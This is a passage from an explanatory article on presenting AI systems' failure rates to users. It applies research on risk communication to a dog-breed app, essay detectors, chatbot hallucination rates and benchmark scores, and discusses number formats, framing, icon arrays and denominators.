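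Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker write that no format is best, but some suit certain goals better than others. A company that wants users to check answers more often might see the inflated impression as an advantage. Alarm can be a reasonable goal for a campaign against smoking, but in a behavior summary, "1 in 25" would make the app seem less reliable than it is on photographs of whole dogs and could lead people to reject good answers.

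Unequal totals can also mislead readers. The dog app failed on 36 out of 900 photographs of whole dogs and 24 out of 100 of partly hidden ones. A reader who compares only 36 and 24 would conclude that the app does worse with whole dogs, although it fails on them at one-sixth the rate. A well-known pair of experiments found that people respond more to the first number than to the total, but later results conflict, so the review does not settle how common this mistake is. It does find strong evidence that people calculate more accurately when the totals match. Writing the rates as "4 out of 100" and "24 out of 100" avoids the problem and loses no information, as long as the summary also says how many photographs the testers used.

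Extra decimals make a number look precise but also make it harder to remember. In one large experiment, people remembered a percentage chance of cancer best as a whole number, and their recall got worse with each decimal place up to the third. They also trusted figures with at most one decimal place more than figures with several, and more digits tended to make the risk seem higher. The reviewers rate these findings as weak evidence because they come from a single experiment, although a credible one. Test scores for AI models often differ by fractions of a percentage point, and a company will want to show those differences. But rounding 5.87% to 6% removes nothing a user needs when deciding whether to check an answer.

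Rounding becomes misleading when a rate is close to zero, so 0.4% should not be written as 0%. Writing it as "4 in 1,000" avoids the decimal point, which some readers struggle with, but then the other rates in the summary should also be out of 1,000.

A discloser may want to give a range instead, such as "4% to 8%", because a test on a limited number of photographs can't establish the rate exactly. Weak evidence suggests that people answer questions about a single figure more accurately than questions about a range. How ranges affect trust remains unclear. A reasonable compromise is to give the single figure first, then the range for readers who want it. Open-ended limits such as "up to 1 in 10" are a worse choice. In three findings of moderate credibility, people did better with a plain count. An advertisement for software that is "up to 99% accurate" has the same defect, and it also doesn't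 rule out much lower accuracy.

### Successes or failures

An app that gets 6% of photographs wrong gets 94% right, and its maker will usually prefer to publish the second figure. Psychologists call this choice framing, and it affects how people respond to the same facts. In all eleven findings on good outcomes, such as a vaccine working, the outcome seemed more likely when people read the chance of success than when they read the chance of failure. The evidence on bad outcomes is moderate, since only about half of the findings show that a side effect seems more likely when the text states how many people get it rather than how many don't.

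Framing also affects what people intend to do. The reviewers found strong evidence that people are more willing to choose a treatment when told what share of patients benefit than when told what share do not. They found equally strong evidence that people are less willing to take a drug when told what share of patients suffer a side effect than when told what share do not.

A summary meant to tell users about failures therefore can't report only successes, but reporting only failures would bias readers in the opposite direction. The obvious remedy is to print both, as in "right in 94 out of 100 photographs, wrong in 6", so that the company doesn't choose the frame. The few experiments that gave readers both figures had results too inconsistent to show how well this works.

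The order of good and bad news may also matter. In one credible experiment, people who read about the benefits first thought side effects were more likely and more worrying, and were better at telling which side effect was more common. Product descriptions nearly always begin with strengths. If the result carries over to software, putting limitations second would not make readers take them less seriously or understand them less well.

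### Words and examples

Words such as "rare" require no arithmetic, but people disagree on what they mean. The European Commission has tried to standardize several of them for drug leaflets, defining a "common" side effect as one that affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 users. But twelve highly credible findings show that people judge a side effect as more likely, more worrying or both when they read the official word instead of the numbers it stands for.

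Outside that scale, a word's effect is harder to predict. Strong evidence shows that people respond differently to words than to numbers, but words raised perceived risk in some findings and lowered it in others. In one experiment, words made small risks seem larger and large risks seem smaller. A company that writes "errors are rare" for a failure rate of 0.1% might alarm its users needlessly, while "sometimes makes mistakes" could understate a rate of 24%. In eight of ten findings, words also had a stronger effect than numbers on what people intended to do. People were less willing to take a drug with "rare" side effects than one whose side effects came with a figure.

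PIF recommends putting a number next to every such word. This at least shows readers what the writer meant by "rare", although the review found too little consistent evidence to say whether the pair works better than the number alone. Labels that evaluate a number, such as "normal" and "abnormal" in medicine, may help people place a test result in the right category and can also make their reactions to it stronger, though the evidence for both effects is weak. For the dog app, "worse than most owners" could give readers the gist that "24%" lacks. It also gives whoever writes the label considerable power over how readers react, so others should be able to check the comparison behind it.

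A summary may also include an example of a failure, such as a photograph of a beagle behind a fence that the app mistook for a basset hound. Examples make a limitation easy to picture, but they also affect how often readers think it occurs. In three experiments on medical risks, stories about people who had suffered a harm made it seem more likely, even though readers were also given the number. A fourth experiment found no effect. Reviewers rated this evidence as moderate. In another experiment, people answered questions about the risk less accurately when the share of stories with bad outcomes didn't match the actual rate. One vivid error next to a failure rate of 4% may therefore make failures seem more common than that.

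### What a flag from a detector means

Natural frequencies matter for AI products that sort cases, such as programs that flag an essay as machine-written or a payment as fraudulent. Someone who receives a flag wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, but the product's error rates may not show this directly.

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, and a chatbot wrote 100 of them. A detector flags 90 of the chatbot's essays. It also flags 45 of the 900 essays that students wrote themselves.

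| | Machine-written | Human-written | All essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 135 essays, and 45 of them are by humans. One in three flagged students is wrongly accused.

The company can truthfully advertise that 95% of human essays pass, since 855 out of 900 do. It could also claim 94.5% accuracy, because the detector is right about 945 of the 1,000 essays. A teacher who reads "95%" may take it for the chance that a flagged student cheated, which is only 67%. The 95% is a share of all human essays, but the teacher needs the share of flagged essays that are machine-written. Human essays outnumber machine-written ones by nine to one, so the detector wrongly flags 45 human essays (5%) while catching 90 machine-written ones (90%).

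The teacher's mistake comes from two well-known errors, which *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* describes in physicians. The first is confusing the share of real cases that a test catches (90% for the detector) with the chance that a positive result is correct. The second is neglecting the base rate, which is how common the condition is.

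The share of flagged students who are innocent depends on the base rate, which here is the proportion of essays written by a chatbot. If a chatbot wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the same detector would flag 18 of those and 49 of the 980 human ones, so 49 of the 67 flagged students, or 73%, would be innocent. If a chatbot wrote 500, the detector would flag 450 of those and 25 human essays, and only about 5% of the flagged students would be innocent. "95% of human essays pass" is true in each case because the detector's error rates stay the same.

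The same calculation with probabilities uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(human | flagged) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.045 / 0.135 = 1/3

Here 0.90 and 0.10 are the shares of human and machine-written essays, 0.05 is the chance that the detector flags a human essay, and the last 0.90 is the chance that it flags a machine-written one. Gigerenzer explains that this is harder than working with counts because a percentage such as 5% leaves out the size of the group it came from, so the reader has to multiply each rate by its group's share of the essays. The counts 90 and 45 already reflect the group sizes, so the reader only has to add them and divide one by the total.

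### Can people do this calculation?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage first tested the idea in *How to improve Bayesian reasoning without instruction* (1995) and found that people solved Bayesian problems much more often when the percentages were written as counts. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* credits them with starting decades of research on why. Gigerenzer later gave 160 gynecologists a problem about breast cancer screening, in which a woman with a positive mammogram had about a 9% chance of cancer. When the problem used percentages, 60% of the gynecologists put her chance at 80% to 90%. After a training session on natural frequencies, 87% could work out the answer.

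Most people without training still can't solve the problem when it is presented in natural frequencies. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined twenty years of studies and confirmed that natural frequencies help. But 76% of participants, including medical professionals, still got the answer wrong, according to *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025).

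Schulz and colleagues also tested an alternative, the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a positive result is for a real case than for any other. For the essay detector it is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. The odds that an essay is machine-written start at 100 to 900, and a flag multiplies the first number by 18. The odds become 1,800 to 900, or 2 to 1, so again one in three flagged students is innocent.

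In their trial, 167 fifth-year medical students and 162 psychology students each worked on a problem about a virus test in two formats, natural frequencies and likelihood ratios. They had to find the chance that a person with a positive result was infected, and 36.2% succeeded with natural frequencies, compared with 21.6% with likelihood ratios. The advantage of natural frequencies was not clear among the psychology students, who are closer to lay users than the medical students are. The most common error with natural frequencies was to report the share of infected people who test positive, the same mistake the teacher makes.

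The order reversed when a person tested positive twice, with only 4.9% answering correctly using natural frequencies and 10.6% using likelihood ratios. A teacher who runs flagged essays through a second detector faces this harder problem, and the two detectors may well flag the same innocent students for their plain style.

The students found natural frequencies easier to understand, but they rated the same test as more accurate when they saw likelihood ratios. A company could exploit that difference by advertising that a flag makes cheating "18 times more likely".

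If most university students fail at this calculation, the writer of a behavior summary should do it for the public and print the result, for example "Out of 100 essays that the detector flags, about 33 are by humans". This is a single rate again, so a percentage would work equally well. Trevena and colleagues mention this option for medical tests. Schulz and colleagues object that no single answer is valid for everyone, because the base rate differs from case to case. The objection applies to essays too, since a company can't know how many students in a given class use a chatbot. The company can state its assumption and add a second case, saying that about 33 out of 100 flagged essays are by humans if one essay in ten is machine-written, and about 73 if one in fifty is. Teachers who think that cheating is uncommon in their class would then see that most flags there are likely to be wrong.

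### Rules for writing a rate

The grades below come from the 2025 review unless marked otherwise in the table. They apply to health information, and several rules go slightly beyond what the experiments tested.

| Rule | Example | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name the cases that the rate is out of | "6% of photographs", not "a 6% chance of error" | Expert consensus from 2013; not a grade from the review |
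| Use a percentage or a count out of 100, and keep to one of them | "4%" and "24%", or "4 in 100" and "24 in 100" | Strong that both make a risk seem equally large; insufficient on which is easier to read; weak for keeping to one |
| Avoid "1 in X" | "4 in 100", not "1 in 25" | Strong that it inflates the perceived risk; weak that it makes comparison harder |
| Give all rates the same total | "4 in 100" and "24 in 100", not "36 in 900" and "24 in 100" | Strong for calculating; insufficient for ranking and recall |
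| Round to whole numbers, except near zero | "6%", not "5.87%" | Weak |
| Put a single figure before any range | "6% (range 4% to 8%)" | Weak that single figures are easier to read; the order itself is untested |
| State both failures and successes | "Wrong in 6 out of 100, right in 94" | Strong that framing changes what people intend to do; insufficient on whether stating both corrects it |
| Don't let a word replace the number | "0.1% of answers", not "rarely" | Strong that words change the response; insufficient on adding a word to the number |
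| Treat examples of failures with care | One striking error can make a low rate seem high | Moderate |
| For a detector, state how many flags are wrong and at what base rate | "About 33 of 100 flagged essays are by humans if 10 in 100 essays are machine-written" | A meta-analysis supports natural frequencies over percentages for this problem; the review has not graded them, and the finished sentence is untested |

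For the dog app, a line that follows these rules might read: "Out of 100 photographs that show the whole dog, the app gets the breed right in 96 and wrong in 4. If part of the dog is hidden, it gets 76 right and 24 wrong."

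## Do icon arrays help readers understand a failure rate?

A designer can also draw the dog app's two failure rates as icon arrays. An icon array is a grid of symbols, often 100, in which colored or shaded symbols mark the cases where something happened. In the pair below, each square stands for one photograph, and a filled square marks a wrong answer.

```
Whole dog visible        Part of the dog hidden

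□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □      □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □      □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □      □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □      □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □      □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □      □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □      □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □      ■ ■ ■ ■ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □      ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
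■ ■ ■ ■ □ □ □ □ □ □      ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
```

The empty squares are meant to counter denominator neglect, the habit of noticing the 24 in "24 out of 100" and overlooking the 100. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely, 2012) notes that this habit is a particular problem when people judge a treatment by comparing treated and untreated groups of different sizes. In a grid, readers see the right answers along with the wrong ones and can judge the share of wrong answers without arithmetic.

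Icon arrays should matter most to people who struggle with numbers. Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer (2009) tested this idea in *Using Icon Arrays to Communicate Medical Risks* with 59 adults aged 62 to 77 and 112 university students. Participants answered questions about how aspirin affects the risk of a stroke or heart attack and about a hypothetical new drug. *Decision making with visualizations*, a later article on how people use charts, cites the study as showing that icon arrays can help people overcome low numeracy.

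Medical writers still rely on findings of this kind. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, describes a typical array of 100 human figures and says that arrays substantially improve comprehension, even among people with very low numeracy. Later experiments give less reason to be confident that arrays help.

### Arrays against bar graphs, text and tables

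In *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph*, Scalia, Schubbe and colleagues (2021) showed 407 people the five-year risks of major stroke and death after three treatments for a blocked neck artery. Of those who saw icon arrays, 61% answered all three questions correctly, compared with 59% of those who saw a bar graph. When participants then saw both, 66% preferred the bar graph, and one participant called the person-shaped icons in the array "somewhat redundant and busy looking".

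The bar graph left out the patients who neither had a stroke nor died, information that arrays are supposed to add. Its readers did just as well without that information, but they were only asked which treatment had the highest or lowest risk, which they could answer without thinking about the total. In the large 2025 review of health numbers, Ancker and colleagues found that people do better at calculations with a bar chart that has numbers on it than with numbers or a chart alone.

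In *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, van Strien-Knippenberg, Timmermans and colleagues (2024) gave 219 women the ten-year survival rates for three options after breast cancer surgery. Each woman saw the rates as an icon array, a bar graph or a block of text. In the array group, 82% correctly answered all three questions about which option was better, compared with 84% in each of the other two groups. On four questions about exact numbers, 30% of the array group, 36% of the bar graph group and 42% of the text group got every answer right.

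None of these differences was statistically significant, though the sample was only large enough to detect medium-sized effects. The researchers suggest that their text was simply good. It had a separate block for each option, and readers didn't need a legend.

McDowell and colleagues (2019) tested whether icon arrays add anything to a table, using a fact box on prostate cancer screening. Participants saw the table alone, the table with one array that combined benefits and harms, or the table with a separate array for each. The researchers ran the trial face to face and again online, and both times reported that the three versions worked about equally well.

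Abukmail, Bakhit and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, recalculated the scores for questions about future outcomes. Face to face, people who saw icons got 80% right and people who saw only the table got 74%. Online, the icons group got 60% and the table group 75%. A real benefit from icons should not reverse online, where most people would read a behavior summary. Ancker and colleagues do report one benefit from the same experiments, in which people were better at picking the more likely outcome from separate arrays than from the box alone.

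Abukmail and colleagues found eleven trials, and no visual format was consistently best. Icon arrays did beat tables in two of them, by 72% to 61% among men reading about prostate screening and by 62% to 58% among women reading about breast screening.

### Ranges and moving icons

A designer may want the array to show a range instead of a single rate. Recchia, Lawrence and Freeman (2021), in *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, tested three ways of doing this. They gave 1,300 UK residents a fictional genetic report that put a woman's risk of ovarian cancer at "about 2 to 5 out of 8". Some participants got only the text. The others also saw eight icons, with the uncertain ones marked by arrows, a gradual fade or an intermediate gray.

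No design did better than the others. People who saw an array of any design remembered the numbers somewhat better than people who saw only text, averaging 3.8 correct answers out of 8 instead of 3.2. They also did slightly better on two of the three measures of gist. Every array in the trial included a range, so the trial can't show whether the range made the picture harder to read. In interviews before the trial, one person thought the gray figures were women who had not had treatment.

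Animation seems to do more harm than good. In *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks*, Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues (2012) asked 4,198 US adults to choose between two equally effective cancer treatments. One caused mouth and throat problems in 16% of patients and the other in 14%. Each participant saw the risks in one of ten versions of an icon array. Two versions were still images, with the colored icons grouped at the bottom or scattered over the grid. In the other eight, icons appeared one at a time, shuffled, or moved from scattered positions into a group.

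None of the animations was significantly better than the still, grouped array on any measure, and most were significantly worse on at least one. People did worst with a version that made them press a button to shuffle the icons. Among participants with higher numeracy, 68% of those who used it chose the better treatment, compared with 85% of those who saw the still, grouped array. The researchers suspect that the movement kept these people from counting the icons.

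### Graph literacy

Graph literacy is the ability to understand information in graphs. Scalia and colleagues measured it with a short test of four questions, such as estimating a percentage from a pie chart or finding how many more men than women an icon array shows. They cite an estimate that a third of American adults have low graph literacy.

Their own trial suggests that numeracy and graph literacy matter far more than the choice of picture. Half the participants had a perfect score on a test that combined the two skills. Of these, 82% fully understood the array and 73% the bar graph. Among everyone else, the figures were 40% and 45%.

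Icon arrays may help least with some of the readers who most need help. NewsLab, a website for journalists, describes a study of people in the United States and Germany in which visual aids made judgments about treatments much more accurate, even among people with low numeracy, but those who also had low graph literacy did not benefit. Scalia and colleagues cite a survey in which people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, understood bar graphs significantly better than icon arrays.

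In the British trial of ranges, by contrast, people who had not finished secondary school gained the most from having an array as well as text. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis, and they didn't test a bar graph. The results are compatible if an array helps people with little schooling but a bar graph would help them at least as much.

### Does the picture make failures look rarer?

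An array can also change how large a risk seems. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a chance seems smaller when shown as 4 colored icons among 96 white ones than when written as "4%" or "4 in 100". They also found strong evidence that showing only the 4 colored icons, without the unaffected cases, makes the chance seem larger than either the number or the full grid does. The findings conflict on whether it also makes people more worried than the full grid does.

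A company could therefore make its app look a little better by replacing its failure rate with a full grid, and a critic could make the same app look worse by drawing only the four failures. Printing the number and the full grid together avoids both problems. There is strong evidence that adding a full grid to a count such as "4 in 100" does not change how large the chance seems or how much it concerns people.

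The full grid may also be easier to remember than the affected icons alone, although only one experiment supports this. Results conflict on whether adding a full grid to a number helps people find or remember the number. Ancker and colleagues found weak evidence that adding the grid helps people pick the larger of two chances.

### Which icons, how many and where?

The review has strong evidence that people remember an array of human figures better than an array of blocks. Three findings in the review suggest that the icons' shape doesn't affect how large the risk looks. But *Investigating Perceptual Biases in Icon Arrays* (2022) cites earlier research in which people perceived a higher risk when the icons were more lifelike.

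Human figures make sense for drugs because the rate is a percentage of patients. The dog app's rate is a percentage of photographs, so a grid with 4 colored people would wrongly suggest that the app fails for 4 users in 100. Icons shaped like photographs would match what the rate measures, but a comparison of people and blocks can't show whether they would be as memorable as people.

An icon array of 100 figures usually works better than one of ten, in which 2 in 100 is only a fifth of a figure. Bradley, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, showed 858 people in the UK the risks of childbirth in one of seven formats. When asked whether 2 in 100 or 4 in 100 was the bigger risk, 15% of those who saw ten human figures got it wrong, compared with 2% of those who saw 100.

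Some participants who scored low on numeracy preferred the array of ten figures, but they compared risks less well with it than with the array of 100. A company that asks its users which array they like could easily choose the wrong one. However, the researchers did not run significance tests, and 86% of the participants had been to university.

Grouping the colored icons helps people compare two arrays (moderate evidence). Scattering them shows that failures happen at random, but makes their number harder to judge. Arrays also seem to work better inside a table. Recchia and colleagues found that people remembered slightly more of the numbers this way than when each array stood alone with its own labels. Simpler arrays also tend to be easier to understand. In trials that Abukmail and colleagues reviewed, people understood arrays better when they showed two treatments rather than four, or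 only survival rather than survival and several causes of death. A grid that shows only right and wrong answers is therefore a safer choice than one with a color for each type of error.

Even a good layout doesn't make small differences easy to see. In the trial by Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, only 47% of the less numerate participants and 65% of the more numerate ones who saw still, grouped arrays side by side could say which treatment had the 16% risk and which had the 14% risk. The dog app's 4 and 24 are much easier to tell apart. Two chatbots with error rates of 14% and 16% would need the numbers next to the grids.

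### Rare failures and AI systems

A grid of 100 icons can't show a rate between 0% and 1% without dividing an icon. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 10,000 answers. One colored icon out of 100 would exaggerate the rate a hundredfold, and a blank grid would suggest the failure never happens. One colored icon out of 1,000 would still exaggerate it tenfold. A grid of 10,000 has 100 icons on each side, so on a phone screen 7 centimeters wide each icon would be 0.7 millimeters across, and the reader would have to find the single colored one.

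The problem gets worse when common and rare failures appear together. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* had to cover risks from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5. On a grid of 10,000 icons, large enough to show the smallest risk as one icon, the largest would take up 2,000.

A number line can cover such a range if each step stands for a chance ten times larger than the last. In the experiments that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, these lines also showed the chances of other events for comparison. The lines made risks seem larger and more worrying than "1 in X" did, but the reviewers could not tell whether the scale or the comparisons caused this. In *Number Lines Can Be More Effective at Facilitating Adults’ Performance*, Mielicki, Fitzsimmons and colleagues report that number lines can also help people solve health ratio problems better than arrays do, but their participants were college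 students. For a single rare failure, a sentence with the count is simpler than any of these pictures.

None of these experiments showed people the failure rate of an AI system. As with number formats, the advice on reading and comparing, such as grouping the icons and using 100 of them, probably applies to AI failure rates better than the findings on worry do. If the dog app's screen has room, the company could put the two grids below the sentence that gives the numbers. Otherwise it can leave them out, because the experiments haven't firmly established any benefit from adding them.

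## Which failures should be counted, and out of what?

So far, every rate for the dog app has been a percentage of photographs. A chatbot's failure rate could be a percentage of several different things, and research on weather forecasts shows how readers interpret a percentage when they aren't told what it is a percentage of.

A forecast of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means that rain falls on 3 out of 10 days that follow weather like today's. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens to choose whether it meant rain on 30% of such days, for 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose days. Only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did, and the most common answer there was time. A few people in New York and Berlin thought that 3 out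 of 10 meteorologists expected rain. According to Begley, Susan Joslyn, who led a later study of 450 American college students, estimated that only about half the population knows the correct meaning.

People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the correct reading, days (a correlation of 0.2). The misreading did little harm, since people would take an umbrella at similar probabilities whichever reading they chose (51% to 56% on average).

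Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many of them thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

### One chatbot, four failure rates

Saying that a chatbot has "a 2% error rate" can cause the same confusion. Suppose 100 people each have two conversations with it, with five answers per conversation and ten factual claims per answer. Checkers find 40 false claims.

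| Counted out of | Total | Number with an error | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% |
| Answers | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Conversations | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| Users | 100 | 12 | 12% |

All four rates are correct, and the highest is thirty times the lowest.

The choice of which failures to count, and out of what, can change which of two models looks better. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that o3 made false claims slightly less often than GPT-4o (12.7% of claims against 12.9%), but more of o3's answers contained at least one major false claim (22.0% against 20.6%).

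The two rates can also move in opposite directions between tests. In that chart, GPT-5 Thinking got 4.5% of claims wrong and made a major error in 4.8% of answers. AIGazine, citing a later OpenAI system card, reports 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of answers for a model of the same name. The two tests must have differed in their questions, their grading or the version of the model.

For most users, the best unit is the answer, because they decide whether to accept or check one answer at a time. A rate per claim can also fall without the answer becoming safer to use. If an answer contains one false claim and nine true ones, 10% of its claims are wrong, but adding ten trivial true claims cuts that to 5%. A rate per user is more informative for rare and serious harms, where people want to know how many users were affected.

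### From one answer to fifty

Someone who reads that 2 in 100 answers are wrong may not realize how soon they are likely to get one. If failures are independent, meaning that one wrong answer makes the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one failure in 50 answers is:

1 − 0.98^50 = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

So a person has an 18% chance of getting at least one wrong answer if they ask 10 questions, 64% if they ask 50, and 87% if they ask 100.

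Real failures cluster by topic, so they are not independent. Suppose a tenth of all questions concern local building rules, and the chatbot gets 20% of those wrong and everything else right. Its overall failure rate is still 2%. If each user asks 50 questions on a single topic, those asking about building rules will almost certainly get at least one wrong answer, and about ten on average, while everyone else will get none. Only about 10% of users then see a failure, and the 64% figure, which assumes independence, is wrong for every user. Errors can also cluster within a conversation, when later answers build on an earlier mistake.

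OpenAI's chart is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The model o3 made about nine claims per answer. If each had an independent 12.7% chance of being false, about 70% of answers would contain a false claim, far more than the 22% in the chart. Part of that gap must arise because the chart counts only answers with a major error.

Clustering may also expose users to more failures than a test suggests. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats possible tasks as points on a line. The AI system has the right answer at scattered points and has to estimate between them, so its expected error is largest in the middle of a gap. He compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long, weak spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 meters. If the gaps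 vary at random, as in his full model, the gap a user's question falls in is on average twice as long as the average gap.

Better models have smaller gaps, but not necessarily more even ones. With twice as many pylons, the spans would be 1 and 4 meters, and the walker would still spend 80% of the distance on the longer ones. This result is theoretical and assumes that people's questions fall evenly along the line. Developers probably train their models most heavily on what people ask most, which would reduce the effect. Uneven gaps are still a reason to describe failures by topic. People who would sensibly avoid a system without knowing where it fails can still use it for the topics it handles well, if they know which those are.

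### When the chatbot doesn't answer

A chatbot can also say "I don't know" or refuse, and testers have to decide how to count those responses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One got 24% right and the other 22%, so ranking them by accuracy would put them almost level. But the first got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%, while the second got 26% wrong and declined 52%.

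More recent scores show how confusing the resulting rates can be. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. It reports the share of questions each model gets right and a net score, the number of right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. The counts below follow from these scores and the test's definitions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Published "hallucination rate" |
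|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11% |

The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully right, which for Fable 5.1 is 22 out of 32, or 69%. It measures how often a model guesses when it should have admitted ignorance. Of the 90 questions to which Fable 5.1 gave a clearly right or wrong answer, it got about a quarter wrong. This figure is closest to what a user needs, because someone looking at an answer already knows that the chatbot didn't decline. A lay reader given the 69% instead would probably think that most of what Fable 5.1 states is false.

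These are difficult questions, so the failure rate in everyday use should be lower. Models have also improved quickly. In November 2025, the leading models had net scores only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), and Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54.

Refusals can matter a great deal to a biologist and not at all to someone who wants recipes. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the firm Vals AI in which a second Anthropic model answered whatever Fable 5 refused. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the pair scored 93.18%. When refusals counted as failures, the score fell to 55.56%. The same change lowered Vals AI's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

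The simplest remedy is to give three counts for each kind of question: right, wrong and no answer. If a company then lowers its failure rate by making the chatbot refuse more often, readers can see that, and they can decide for themselves whether a refusal would bother them.

### One model, very different scores

AI success rates now differ greatly between kinds of task. AI models reached 94% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI system's work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's.

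Differences between models explain little of this gap. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's scores as 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. In Anthropic's table, the same model scores about 21% on the freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra therefore fails on about 2, 27 or 79 in 100 tasks, depending on the test. The average of its three scores, 64%, is far from its scores on both FrontierMath and the freelance projects.

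Even within one kind of task, the failure rate depends on how testers select the cases, as with the user-flagged conversations in the GPT-6 Astra system card. OpenAI built some of the card's safety tests around conversations its earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

Relative improvements, like the "nearly half" in the Lipitor advertisement, leave out the starting rate. In *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, Peters reports a 52.5% drop in false claims on high-stakes questions, which could be a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 0.2% to 0.095%.

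### What people infer from a few answers

Without a breakdown by task, users have to guess from their own experience where else a model will succeed. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such guesses across 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

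For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. For example, they didn't think a correct answer about a television comedy had any bearing on arithmetic. When the questions were related, failures affected them more than successes. A statistical model trained on the responses estimated a 46% chance that people would revise their view after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

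These inferences often make sense for people but not for AI. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, worked out an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. It kept track of which players had swapped positions in a soccer match, then got an almost identical problem wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) mentions a related pattern called "potemkin understanding", in which a model can define a concept such as metaphor but fails to recognize examples of it.

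Because of such mistakes, a better model can give worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in use as a sum over all questions x:

performance = Σ h(x) · t(x)

Here h(x) is the share of use that goes to question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If people correctly use A only for arithmetic, A is always right. If they assume B can do all mathematics and divide their questions equally among the three subjects, B is right only two-thirds of the time, even though it can do more than A.

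The researchers then checked whether eight real models were right where people would expect them to be. GPT-4 did best for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who required 99% confidence. However, the eight scores at that threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the confidence figures came from the trained statistical model, not directly from people. This suggests that capable models can inspire false confidence, but it is weak evidence of how large the problem is, and the models are now old.

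*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people expect AI to struggle with whatever is hard for humans. ChatGPT's success on 414 school mathematics problems was unrelated to how many people had gotten each problem wrong, but participants who had to predict its performance expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. They also lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

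In a second experiment, participants made 60 choices between a human and the AI and learned the result each time. The AI got 66% right on both easy and hard problems, while humans got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 55% of participants settled on that policy and 34% used the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% settled on the best policy and 15% used the AI for everything. Even with thirty results on each kind of problem, many people did not learn to use the AI only for the hard ones.

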